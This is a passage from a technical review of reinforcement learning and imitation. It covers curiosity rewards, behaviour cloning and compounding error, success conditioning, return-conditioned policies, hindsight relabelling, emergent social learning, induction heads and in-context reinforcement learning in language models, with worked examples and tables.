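Level 3 takes place in daylight, like Level 1, and the agent got much further there than agents trained on Level 3 from scratch. Level 2 is dark, and at first the agent made almost no progress. After further training it did better than the agents that had started on Level 2, so it had apparently learned useful skills that it couldn't apply until it got used to how the level looked.

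Further training on Level 3 made the agent worse. It reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and could already predict everything leading up to it, so it had almost no intrinsic reward left and its policy gradually deteriorated. Meinert and colleagues point out that Never Give Up has a related weakness when an agent lives one long life, because lifelong novelty fades as the world becomes familiar and episodic novelty depends on episodes that end.

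Skills learned from curiosity can also transfer to unfamiliar objects. After 700 interactions, a real robot arm trained directly on disagreement made contact with new objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements. Pathak and colleagues measured only whether the arm touched or moved an object, which is much easier than using one for a purpose.

Curiosity gives the robot no particular reason to be careful on the stairs. The Mario agent learned to avoid enemies even though it got no reward for surviving, probably because dying cut off its access to new parts of the game. By contrast, a robot that falls downstairs sees images unlike any it has seen before, so a reward for prediction error could train it to fall again. Its designer could subtract disagreement from the reward instead of adding it, so that the robot avoids places where its predictions are unreliable,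 but then it would probably never find out what is behind the doorway.

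## Imitating past experience in order to reach a goal

An agent can use imitation to reach a goal when it chooses what to copy based on outcomes. For example, a robot that can't manage stairs could copy recordings of a robot that can, repeat the movements it has made most often, or practise and then copy only the attempts that got it safely to the bottom. All three are called imitation, but they require different information. The first requires a record of another agent's actions, and the second requires only a record of the agent's own. The third also requires a judgement of how each attempt turned out, which is usually a reward.

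### Copying another agent

Behaviour cloning trains a network on each recorded step separately, but when the network acts, one mistake can lead to more. A robot that is good at stairs rarely stumbles, so recordings of it contain few examples of recovering from a stumble. Suppose the network earns 1 point per step while it stays on course, goes wrong at one step in 1,000, and never recovers. It loses about 5 points on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could recover at once, it would lose only 0.1 points in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

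Researchers call this compounding error. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound with the same shape. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, a clone's return falls short of the return of the policy it copies by at most

H² × √(2L̄)

H is the number of steps, and L̄ is the average difference, over recorded states, between the clone's action probabilities and the original's. Compounding error may be one reason Dreamer 4's cloned Minecraft agent usually made a stone pickaxe but seldom an iron one, which takes many more steps.

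One remedy is to let the clone act, then ask the expert what the clone should have done in the states it reached. Another is to let the clone practise with a reward, so that it learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### Repeating oneself

The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago that animals repeat actions that led to reward. Modern reinforcement learning builds on this idea, known as the law of effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) also describes his less famous law of exercise, the idea that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded.

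Computational models have often treated habits as model-free reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats an action because its stored value is high. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, built a model in which taking an action strengthens the habit directly and the outcome plays no part. In its simplest form, the strength H of the habit of taking an action in a given situation changes by the rule

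H ← H + α(a − H)

where a is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it did something else, and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.1, ten left turns in a row raise the strength of turning left from 0 to 0.65, whether or not there was food on the left. The model reproduces a standard sign of habit in animals, which is that they keep working for a reward after it has lost its value to them.

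The term a − H is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly that action was expected. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues looked for this signal in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice heard a burst of tones and got a reward for going to the correct port, left or right, which depended on whether most tones were high or low.

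In one part of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in choosing actions, dopamine followed the reward prediction error. In another part, the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward. The tail signal shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its previous choice for the same sound, and it grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

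Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger extra dopamine in the tail as the mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side they had been moving towards. The light had no immediate effect on their choices, and the mice did not seek out places where they received it, so it probably acted as a teaching signal rather than a direct prompt to move or a reward. Mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail learned more slowly and never did as well as the others.

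In a computer model, a learner that used only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it kept choosing left and right equally often. A learner that used only reward prediction errors did learn it, and one that used both learned faster. Reward first made the correct choices more common, and repetition then strengthened whichever choices had become common. Consistent with this, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on mice early in training, but it affected their choices more and more once they were getting over 65% of trials right.

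The policy gradient shows why repetition can't find the food by itself. Suppose a rat turns right with probability p and copies every turn it makes. Its weight θ changes by 1 − p after a right turn and by −p after a left turn, which is again the action taken minus the action expected. The average change is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

An agent trained to imitate all of its own actions learns nothing on average, because the changes to its policy cancel out. Multiplying each change by the reward that followed turns the same rule into REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm.

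Some evidence suggests that people also form habits through repetition. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, trained volunteers over several days on tasks that varied how often they made a choice separately from how much it earned. Choices made more often became stronger habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also finds, by fitting models to people's behaviour, that habits grew with the number of repetitions alone. However, the habits Nebe and colleagues measured had no detectable relation to the habits people reported in everyday life.

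Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object that habits may not be value-free at the level of whole sequences. They describe rats trained on two sequences of actions. The single actions looked habitual, since making a reward less valuable did not reduce them, but the rats performed the sequence that led to that reward less often. Perhaps repetition links the actions together, while the expected outcome still determines whether the rat starts the sequence.

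### Copying what worked

An agent can do much better than repetition by throwing away its failures. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this method, in which an agent makes many attempts, keeps the successful ones, and clones them. If π₀ is the policy that made the attempts, Bayes' rule gives the policy that perfect cloning would produce:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

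An action becomes more probable if it succeeds more often than the agent's average from that state, and less probable if it succeeds less often.

Suppose our robot goes down the stairs forwards half the time and backwards half the time. It succeeds on 60% of forward attempts and 20% of backward ones, so it succeeds on 40% overall. Among its successes, three quarters are forward attempts, and a robot that copies them will go forwards 75% of the time. It can then make new attempts and repeat the process:

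| Rounds of copying | Goes forwards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% |

Each round multiplies the odds of going forwards by three, the ratio of the two success rates. The robot improved because success changed the mix of attempts it copied. Nobody showed it a better way down, and no attempt was better than the best it could already do.

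Russo proves that copying successes exactly never lowers the success rate. The relative gain from changing the action at one state is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their average, squared. In the first round here, the gain is (0.2/0.4)² = 0.25, so the success rate rises by a quarter, from 40% to 50%.

Copying successes helps very little when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, one lever pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%. An agent that starts by pulling each equally often and then copies its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. It would need about 230 rounds of copying to choose the better lever 99% of the time. A learner that estimated the two payout rates could switch to the better lever as soon as it had enough data. Copying successes is therefore cautious and tends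 to fail by leaving the policy almost unchanged.

Russo left open where repeated rounds would lead. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, showed that for a broad class of problems with finitely many states and actions, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. This also holds for graded rewards if each round multiplies each action's probability by its expected return and rescales. For a single choice, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but it becomes very large when the two best actions are nearly equally good.

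Imitating past experience can make an action more likely only if the agent already takes it sometimes. If the robot never holds the handrail, its probability of doing so is zero, and multiplying zero by any success rate leaves it at zero. The agent also has nothing to copy in states from which it never succeeds. Both limits hold even with unlimited data and a perfect network, and they also apply to learning from reward when success never comes.

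With real data, choosing how much to discard is a trade-off. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded games, reports that keeping only the best games gives the network better play to copy but fewer examples, so it generalises less well. The researchers therefore trained the network to imitate all the games first, then trained it more gently on games between top players. A robot can instead collect its own examples. In one method from *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot goes through 20 rounds of making 20 attempts, adding the successes to its training set, and retraining. Because it keeps its old successes, it copies a mixture of all its policies so far, not just the latest.

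### When the policy gradient is imitation

Copying successes can look like an alternative to reinforcement learning, but in one common case the two give the same update. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, learns only from fresh attempts of its own, and subtracts no baseline. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every failed attempt by zero, which leaves

∇J = P(success) × E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | success ]

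The expectation on the right is the direction training would take to clone the successful attempts. The success rate in front of it affects only the size of the step. The rat at the far left junction was an example of this, since its weight changed only when it turned right and found food.

The identity holds only for a single step. That step changes the policy, and REINFORCE then needs new attempts from the changed policy. If an agent instead keeps cloning the same successes until the loss stops falling, it reaches the policy π₊, which can be much further from the original policy than a single step would take it.

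Subtracting a baseline from each reward lets the agent learn from failures as well as successes. If two of eight attempts succeed and the baseline is the average reward of 0.25, each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, the common method for language models, amounts to this kind of weighted supervised learning when rewards are pass-or-fail and every token in an answer gets the same credit.

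Learning from failures can damage a network when the data is old. The log-probability of a failed answer has no lower limit, so training can keep improving its score by making that answer ever less likely, at the expense of everything else the network has learned. This matters less with fresh data, because the model soon stops producing the answer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that dropping the failures gives a stable objective, which is ordinary supervised training weighted by reward. Several well-known methods for language models, including STaR and ReST, drop failures in this way.

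We therefore can't infer much about what a training run can teach from whether it is classed as imitation or reinforcement learning. Where the two overlap, reward affects learning only by determining which attempts the network learns to predict.

### Asking for a high return

Instead of discarding poor attempts, an agent can label every attempt with its return and learn from them all. Most reinforcement learning predicts return from actions. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed in 2019, does the reverse and predicts actions from return. The Decision Transformer of 2021 applied the idea to a transformer that also sees the history of the episode. Both train a return-conditioned policy, using the loss

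L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where g is the return. To use the policy, someone asks for a high return and lets the network fill in the actions, lowering the request by each reward that arrives.

Suppose we train such a policy on the runs of a rat that wandered through the maze at random, found the food in B a quarter of the time, and earned 1 when it did. If we ask for a return of 1, the policy turns left and then right, because every run that earned 1 began that way. If we ask for 0, it turns left at the first junction a third of the time. One network has learned both to find the food and to avoid it, and the runs without food helped to train it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses the name "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" for both such policies and filtered cloning.

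Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the effect of a request by another use of Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

β is the policy that produced the data. The formula contains the probability that an action leads to exactly the requested return. It doesn't contain the action's average return, and the two can point in opposite directions.

For example, a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The data contain both actions equally often. If we ask the policy for a return of 10, it always gambles, since only the gamble has ever returned 10. Copying that action does not make the gamble more likely to succeed, so the policy's average return is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 3.5 for the behaviour in the data and 5 for the safe action.

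This result is consistent with Russo's proof that copying successes never lowers the success rate, since the chance of getting 10 rises from 10% to 20%. The average return falls because "got 10" is the wrong definition of success. Russo warns that setting a threshold on the return can speed up improvement but risks optimising something other than the real objective. Weighting the actions by their average return, as in Brun and Sun's rule, would give the safe action a probability of 5/7 and raise the average return to about 4.1.

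Here we could also fix the problem by asking for a return of 5, but sometimes no request works. Suppose every return is 0 or 1. A good action earns 1 in 90% of cases but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action earns 1 in 10% of cases and makes up the other 90%. Both actions therefore produce the same number of successes, so a policy asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the data and 90% if it always took the good action. If the policy could make new attempts and copy the successes, it would take the good action 90% of the time, but it can't do this when it has only a fixed set of recordings.

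Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which a return-conditioned policy does nearly as well as its user asks:

- **Return coverage:** the requested return occurs in the data with at least some probability α from every starting state.
- **Near determinism:** at each step, the chance that the environment departs from its usual response is at most ε.
- **Consistency:** the request falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

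The average return then falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². In a task of 10 steps, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If ε is 0.01, the bound rises to 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. If the environment is deterministic, the bound is zero, and asking for the best possible return produces the best behaviour, provided that this return occurs in the data.

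Russo notes that writing text is deterministic in this sense, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Luck is therefore less of a problem when a language model copies its own correct answers than when a robot copies its own successful throws.

Coverage can still be a serious problem. In a deterministic task with ten steps, if the recorded agent made the right choice at each step only 10% of the time, a perfect run would turn up on average once in 10 billion episodes. But a few dozen episodes would probably include the right choice at every step at least once, and value learning can use each of those steps separately. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the same effect when they put a ring of penalties around a goal and collected data from a random walk. Nearly every walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal, so the return-conditioned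 policies never learned to earn a positive return.

### Joining two records

Suppose the data contain two kinds of run. One starts at A, passes through M, and ends at a dead end with a return of 0. The other starts at B, passes through M, and reaches the goal with a return of 1. A person who read both records would know how to get from A to the goal through M, although no run in the data follows that route. Combining parts of different runs in this way is called stitching.

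Value learning automatically combines parts of different runs. In the run from B, an action at M led to the goal, so the best action at M has a value of 1. With a discount of 0.9, going from A to M is worth 0.9, even though every run that started at A failed.

Return-conditioned training labels each whole run with one outcome. No run from A earned 1, so the data don't define what the policy should do at A when asked for 1. We could ask for 0 at A and switch to 1 at M, but this breaks the consistency condition and works only if the policy ignores its history. A Decision Transformer conditions on its history, which includes A, and every recorded run that goes from A to M continues to the dead end.

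Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small navigation task with a wall to test whether neural networks overcome the problem by generalising. In an easy version, the usual behaviour from the start led to places where other runs had gone on to the goal. A policy without memory did almost as well as value learning, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added runs that went the wrong way from the start, the policy without memory failed too. It had apparently been following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where its request made a difference.

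Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that more data does not always help return-conditioned methods. They construct a deterministic environment and a dataset that includes every action in every state, yet any return-conditioned method without memory earns at least ½ less than the best return. Labelling actions with later returns can hide which step earned the reward, so two environments with different rewards can produce identical training data, and no learner can then choose the right policy for both.

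The same paper also shows an advantage of imitation. Value learning repeatedly updates its estimates, and the network must represent every function that arises along the way. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of environments in which the network's size must grow in proportion to the number of states to do this. A return-conditioned policy only has to represent the final behaviour, and a small network of fixed size is enough there. This helps explain why value learning can be unstable in practice and why imitation is attractive when the data are good. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, value learning did better on most datasets, but return-conditioned policies could beat it at moving a pen with a simulated hand when there were only 25 human demonstrations. Value learning caught up when there were 5,000.

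Zhou and colleagues use a world model to solve the stitching problem. They train one network to predict what each action does and another to imitate the recorded behaviour, then let the imitator act inside the model. Some imagined runs from A will pass through M and happen to take the turn to the goal. These runs supply the missing record of getting from A to the goal, which a return-conditioned policy can copy. Prediction makes this possible because the model can apply what it learned from B's run to an agent that came from A.

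A newer fix changes the return the agent aims for instead of changing the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to learn the best return that any recorded run went on to earn from each state. The agent uses that return as its target at every step. In our example, the target is 0 at A and 1 at M, which takes the agent to the goal. In a simulated navigation task and on standard benchmarks, this method joined runs and beat earlier return-conditioned policies.

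The basic version can still fail. If the records from A also include runs through a side door that earned 0, asking for 0 gives the agent no reason to prefer M to the door. Liu and colleagues prove that looking further ahead when setting the request can fix this and recover the best policy that the data support. The agent then takes the best outcome from M into account when it chooses at A, which is most of what value learning does. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem of luck, because the best recorded return in the gamble is still 10.

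### Learning from failures in hindsight

All these methods need some successes in the data. Suppose we send the robot to box B and it ends up in C instead. The run failed, but it shows how to get to C, so hindsight relabelling changes the recorded goal from B to C and trains on the run as a success. Every run ends somewhere, so the agent can learn from every run, and no one has to design a reward. The robot may still never learn to reach B, unless what it learns about other boxes carries over to B.

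Hindsight experience replay (2017) uses the relabelled runs for value learning. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, a simpler method, imitates them by training the policy to predict which action the agent took given where it ended up. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this imitation doesn't necessarily improve the policy.

Imitating relabelled runs can even make the policy worse. Suppose a robot has to reach a red or a blue box, and we ask for each equally often. Turning left leads to red 60% of the time and to blue 40% of the time, while turning right does the reverse. The robot already turns left when we ask for red and right when we ask for blue, so it succeeds 60% of the time and can do no better. We then relabel each run with the box it reached. Of the runs that reached red, 60% began with a left turn and 40% with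 a right turn, because some were failed attempts to reach blue. A robot that copies these runs turns left only 60% of the time when we ask for red, and its success rate falls to 52%.

This problem arises because relabelling mixes in behaviour aimed at another goal. If the robot copied only runs in which we had asked for red and it reached red, it would keep turning left every time, but it would no longer learn from failures. Eysenbach and colleagues found a simple change to the method that does guarantee improvement, under some assumptions.

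Contrastive goal-reaching keeps the relabelling but doesn't copy the actions. A network receives a state s, an action a and a possible later state g, and learns to tell whether g really came later in the same run or came from a run chosen at random. If it sees equal numbers of each and learns perfectly, its output is

f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g | s, a) / P(g) ]

This score is positive when the action makes reaching g more likely than usual. In the random rat's data, a quarter of all runs end in B, but half of the runs that begin with a left turn end there, so the left turn scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy then learns to take the action with the highest score for the goal it is given. With the red and blue boxes, it would always turn left for red, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, however many right turns the data contained.

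Imitating past experience is self-supervised prediction, because the training targets come entirely from the agent's own experience. Someone must still give the agent a goal, and choosing the action most likely to reach that goal is equivalent to maximising a reward for being there.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang, Ishaan Javali and colleagues tested whether this objective benefits from much larger networks. Networks for reinforcement learning commonly have two to five layers, far fewer than language models. Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers on simulated walking and object-moving tasks, without demonstrations or rewards. Performance improved 2- to 50-fold, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. A humanoid with a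 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall in a maze.

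## Whether imitation emerges in agents trained at scale

Designers can train an agent to imitate, but an agent may also start copying because it helps meet a different objective. Suppose we reward a robot only for finding food in a maze, and another robot there can already navigate it. If the first robot learns to follow the second, and later takes the same route alone, it has learned to imitate without any reward for imitating. A network trained to predict text might likewise learn to reuse earlier parts of the text.

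People use "emerge" loosely, so we need some tests:

1. **Objective:** copying the example is not itself the training objective.
2. **New tasks:** the agent copies on tasks held out from training.
3. **Removal:** taking away the example takes away the benefit.
4. **Scale:** copying gets stronger with larger networks, more training or longer inputs.

An agent that copied everything it saw, good or bad, could pass all four tests. To find out whether the agent imitates to reach goals, we also need to check whether it prefers to copy what worked.

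### Learning to follow an expert

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed novice agents and trained experts in a grid with three identical-looking goal tiles. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it enters and for each later tile in the correct order, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. A novice can see any expert in its field of view, but it has no record of the experts' actions and gets no reward for following them.

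Reward alone didn't produce imitation. Novices trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method learned to enter one tile and stop, even with experts around. One problem is that watching an expert can't improve the policy while the novice's own return is zero. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the next observation:

L = (1/T) × Σₜ |ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁|

Here sₜ₊₁ is the next observation, ŝₜ₊₁ is the forecast, and T is the number of steps. The expert's next move is part of what the novice will see, so the network has to learn where experts go, even in episodes without reward. Most training runs with this loss eventually beat the experts, although some failed completely. Without experts, the same loss did not help.

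The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, novices didn't learn to rely on experts, presumably because they lost little by finding out for themselves.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the agents to a version with four goals and to two walled mazes, each with new experts. The agents that had learned from reward and prediction followed the new experts and did well, because reward had taught them to watch whichever experts were present. Agents trained directly to imitate the original experts did worse than those experts in all three environments, because they had learned only how that one group behaved.

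Agents that always trained with experts eventually became dependent on them and stopped exploring when left alone. In one run, the researchers switched to training the agent alone in 75% of episodes and with experts in the other 25%. That agent kept its ability to follow experts and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

### Remembering the route after the expert leaves

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) extended the task to a simulated 3D world with hills and obstacles. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden circular order, in either direction. With n spheres, a random guess is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. An expert programmed with the order disappears and reappears during training.

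They measured how much the agent gained from the expert:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for only the first half. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 0 and 10, so its CT is 0.75. If it also remembers the route, it scores 20 even when the expert leaves halfway, and its CT is 1. An agent that scores 20 without help has a CT of 0.

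In a small, flat world, CT first rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. With further training on the same tasks, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by experiment. Agents trained without an expert never reached this stage, so imitation was a step towards independent learning.

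To keep imitation useful, the researchers made the worlds larger, rougher and more varied as the agent improved. They also removed the other components of the method one at a time. The agent scored nothing in a five-sphere task when it lacked any one of memory, an expert, or a loss that directed the network's attention to the expert. When the expert was always present during training, the agent learned to follow it but not to continue alone. An agent trained at full difficulty from the start hardly learned at all in complex worlds.

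The attention loss trains the network to predict where the expert currently is relative to the agent, not where it will be next. The agent failed without this predictive loss, which isn't fully self-supervised because the correct answer comes from a special sensor that the policy never sees. Bhoopchand and colleagues say an agent can learn to imitate purely from its own reward, given knowledgeable companions and a few built-in biases, but those biases matter a great deal here. Both experiments give some support to Silver and colleagues' speculation that reward could drive imitation, but in both, the agent learned to imitate only when reward was combined with a second training signal.

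The trained agent could imitate an expert in worlds it had never seen, including from recordings of a single human player. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit it made went in the direction the expert had shown. Both directions earned the same reward, so the agent must have copied its direction from the expert.

The agent also copied the expert's mistakes, and when the expert demonstrated a wrong order and left, the agent kept repeating that order despite the penalties. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to judge them. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the agent could still find and remember the route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was noise. The agent evidently coped better with noisy movement than with an expert who visited places in the wrong order.

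### A circuit that copies from the context

A network trained only to predict sequences can learn another kind of copying. Suppose a text contains the name "Mira Okafor" and later the word "Mira" again. A transformer can predict "Okafor" even if it never met the name in training. It uses attention heads, which are parts of the network that let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions. Two heads work together:

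1. At each token, a head in an earlier layer records which token came just before. At "Okafor", it records "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", a head in a later layer looks for a position whose record says "Mira". It finds "Okafor" and makes that token more probable as the next one.

The second head is called an induction head. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes the pair as matching a prefix and then copying what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that such heads can repeat arbitrary sequences, so they can work on text unlike the training data. It also argues that they play a major role in in-context learning more generally.

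The same circuit could reuse experience. If a record pairs a red lamp with a left turn and the lamp is red again, the circuit makes a left turn more likely, whether or not the first turn led to food.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much language models depend on induction heads by switching them all off while the models predicted artificial sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A 3-billion-weight model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

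Copying from the context is close to the stated training objective, though not identical to it, because text repeats itself and a network that copies well predicts better. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They found that the training time before an induction head, the circuit that does this copying, appeared grew with the square of the context length.

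### Three explanations for improvement within a context

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a network with fixed weights does better on each successive attempt at a task, given a record of its earlier attempts and rewards in its input. According to *TR-ICRL* (2026), the idea rests on the hypothesis that the network carries out a reinforcement-learning procedure as it processes its input.

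There are two less ambitious explanations. The network might repeat whatever actions are common in the record, regardless of how they turned out. Or the record might help it recognise a kind of task it learned in training, so that it recalls a solution it already had. Several experiments can separate these explanations:

| Experiment | Copying common actions | Recalling a known task | Improving the policy |
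|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the record with poor attempts | Performance stays poor | Performance may jump to a known solution | Performance rises with further attempts |
| Use a task unlike those in training | Copying continues | Recall fails | Improvement continues |
| Swap high and low rewards in the record | No change | A change only if rewards identify the task | Performance gets worse |

### Training on the history of a learner

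Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to improve in this way by having it imitate a learner. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the current observation and the history so far, including rewards and previous episodes. This is behaviour cloning, but the cloned behaviour improves over time. To predict what the learner does in its next episode, the network has to infer what the learner would have learned from the last few. Unlike a return-conditioned policy, the network is not given a target return.

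In one test, an agent in a dark room knew its own position but could find an invisible goal only by stepping on it. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9×9 grid. The grid allows 81² = 6,561 tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 were used in training. With its weights fixed, the network learned the tasks almost perfectly, although most of them were not in its training data. A network trained the same way on expert runs alone usually failed to explore or learn, so it mattered that the training data showed learning in progress.

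Laskin and colleagues also started each network with records from learners at different stages, from nearly random to nearly expert. The network trained on expert runs improved slightly and then stayed near the level of performance in the record. The one trained on learning histories improved every policy until it was nearly optimal, which plain copying can't explain.

A test with ten levers also makes recall a less plausible explanation. The best lever was odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. An agent that relied on what was usual in training would have chosen badly, but the network did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. The situation wasn't completely new, because even-numbered levers had sometimes been best in training.

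The network could also learn faster than its teacher. The researchers kept only every tenth episode of some learning histories, so that each episode showed a larger improvement over the one before. A network trained on these shortened histories needed fewer episodes to learn a new task.

Imitation is the training objective in algorithm distillation, so it does not count as emergent there. The ability to learn from reward does emerge. Reward also shaped the training data, which came from agents trained with reward.

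### Do language models use the rewards they are shown?

Researchers can test for in-context reinforcement learning in a language model without first training it on learning histories. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their earlier attempts with a numerical reward for each, and asked them to try again. The instructions alternated between trying something different and building on the best attempts so far.

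One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 played, and a second copy of it scored each step without knowing the answer. Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once. It solved 49% when it made independent attempts, and 47% when it wrote criticisms of its own work instead of receiving scores.

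Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set all the rewards to zero or showed the model only the last three attempts. This suggests that the model was using the rewards, but a row of zeros also indicates that every attempt failed, which differs from giving the model no information.

In another test, models wrote abstracts for papers published after the models' training ended, with a reward based on how much of the real abstract's wording appeared. Scores rose over 200 rounds, while independent attempts soon stopped improving. A model can't recall an abstract it has never seen, so this result is better evidence of learning from reward. However, such a score can also rise because the answers get longer.

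*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rewards more directly. A 9-billion-parameter model attempted programming problems and simulated science tasks, with its earlier attempts kept in its input. The input showed these attempts with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or no rewards. In all four cases, the model did better than it did without a record of its attempts. Random and missing rewards worked about as well as true ones, and reversed rewards reduced performance only slightly. An agent learning mainly from reward should have done worse without the true rewards.

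They then gave the model ten fixed attempts at a programming problem and counted how often it wrote one of them again. Without seeing them, it did so 16.3% of the time. Seeing them, with no rewards, raised this to 34.3%. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced copying only slightly, and so did an instruction to try a different direction. The table shows how often the model reproduced the worst and best of the ten:

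| What the model saw | Worst attempt reproduced | Best attempt reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Rewards shifted the model's choices weakly in the right direction, but seeing a bad attempt still made the model more likely to repeat it. Kwon and colleagues estimated that reward changed an attempt's log-probability by about 14% as much as showing the attempt did. That figure compares a labelled attempt with an unlabelled one. For the worst attempt, comparing a true label with a reversed one gives about 27%. For the best attempt, the true reward raised the rate of exact copying by more than showing the attempt had.

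Exact copying can't be the whole explanation either. On one set of programming problems, shuffling the lines of the recorded attempts barely changed the average score, from 0.245 to 0.243. Replacing the attempts with attempts at a different problem reduced it to 0.122. The model apparently used the attempts as a guide to what an answer should contain and relied on its training to put one together, which is closer to recall than to policy improvement.

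Kwon and colleagues may disagree with Song and colleagues partly because they used different models and partly because they measured different things. In their comparisons without rewards, Song and colleagues tracked the best result so far, which favours varied attempts, while Kwon and colleagues tracked the average quality of each new attempt. Reversing the rewards in the Game of 24 would help test whether a model uses them, because a model that does should then build on its worst attempts.

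For now, the evidence for true policy improvement is much stronger in networks trained on learning histories than in ordinary language models given raw records. Agents that turn their experience into written lessons or reusable skills may use outcomes better, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test them.

### What changes with scale

The scale test has received the least attention:

| Case | Copying is not the objective | Works on new tasks | Removing the example | Effect of scale |
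|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an expert (Ndousse and colleagues) | Passes | Passes | Benefit disappears, unless training included solo episodes | No comparison of network sizes |
| Remembering a route (Bhoopchand and colleagues) | Passes | Passes | Agent fails if it never sees the expert | Longer training on fixed tasks makes imitation fade |
| Induction heads | Partly passes | Passes | A repeated pattern is needed | The largest of three models depended on them less |
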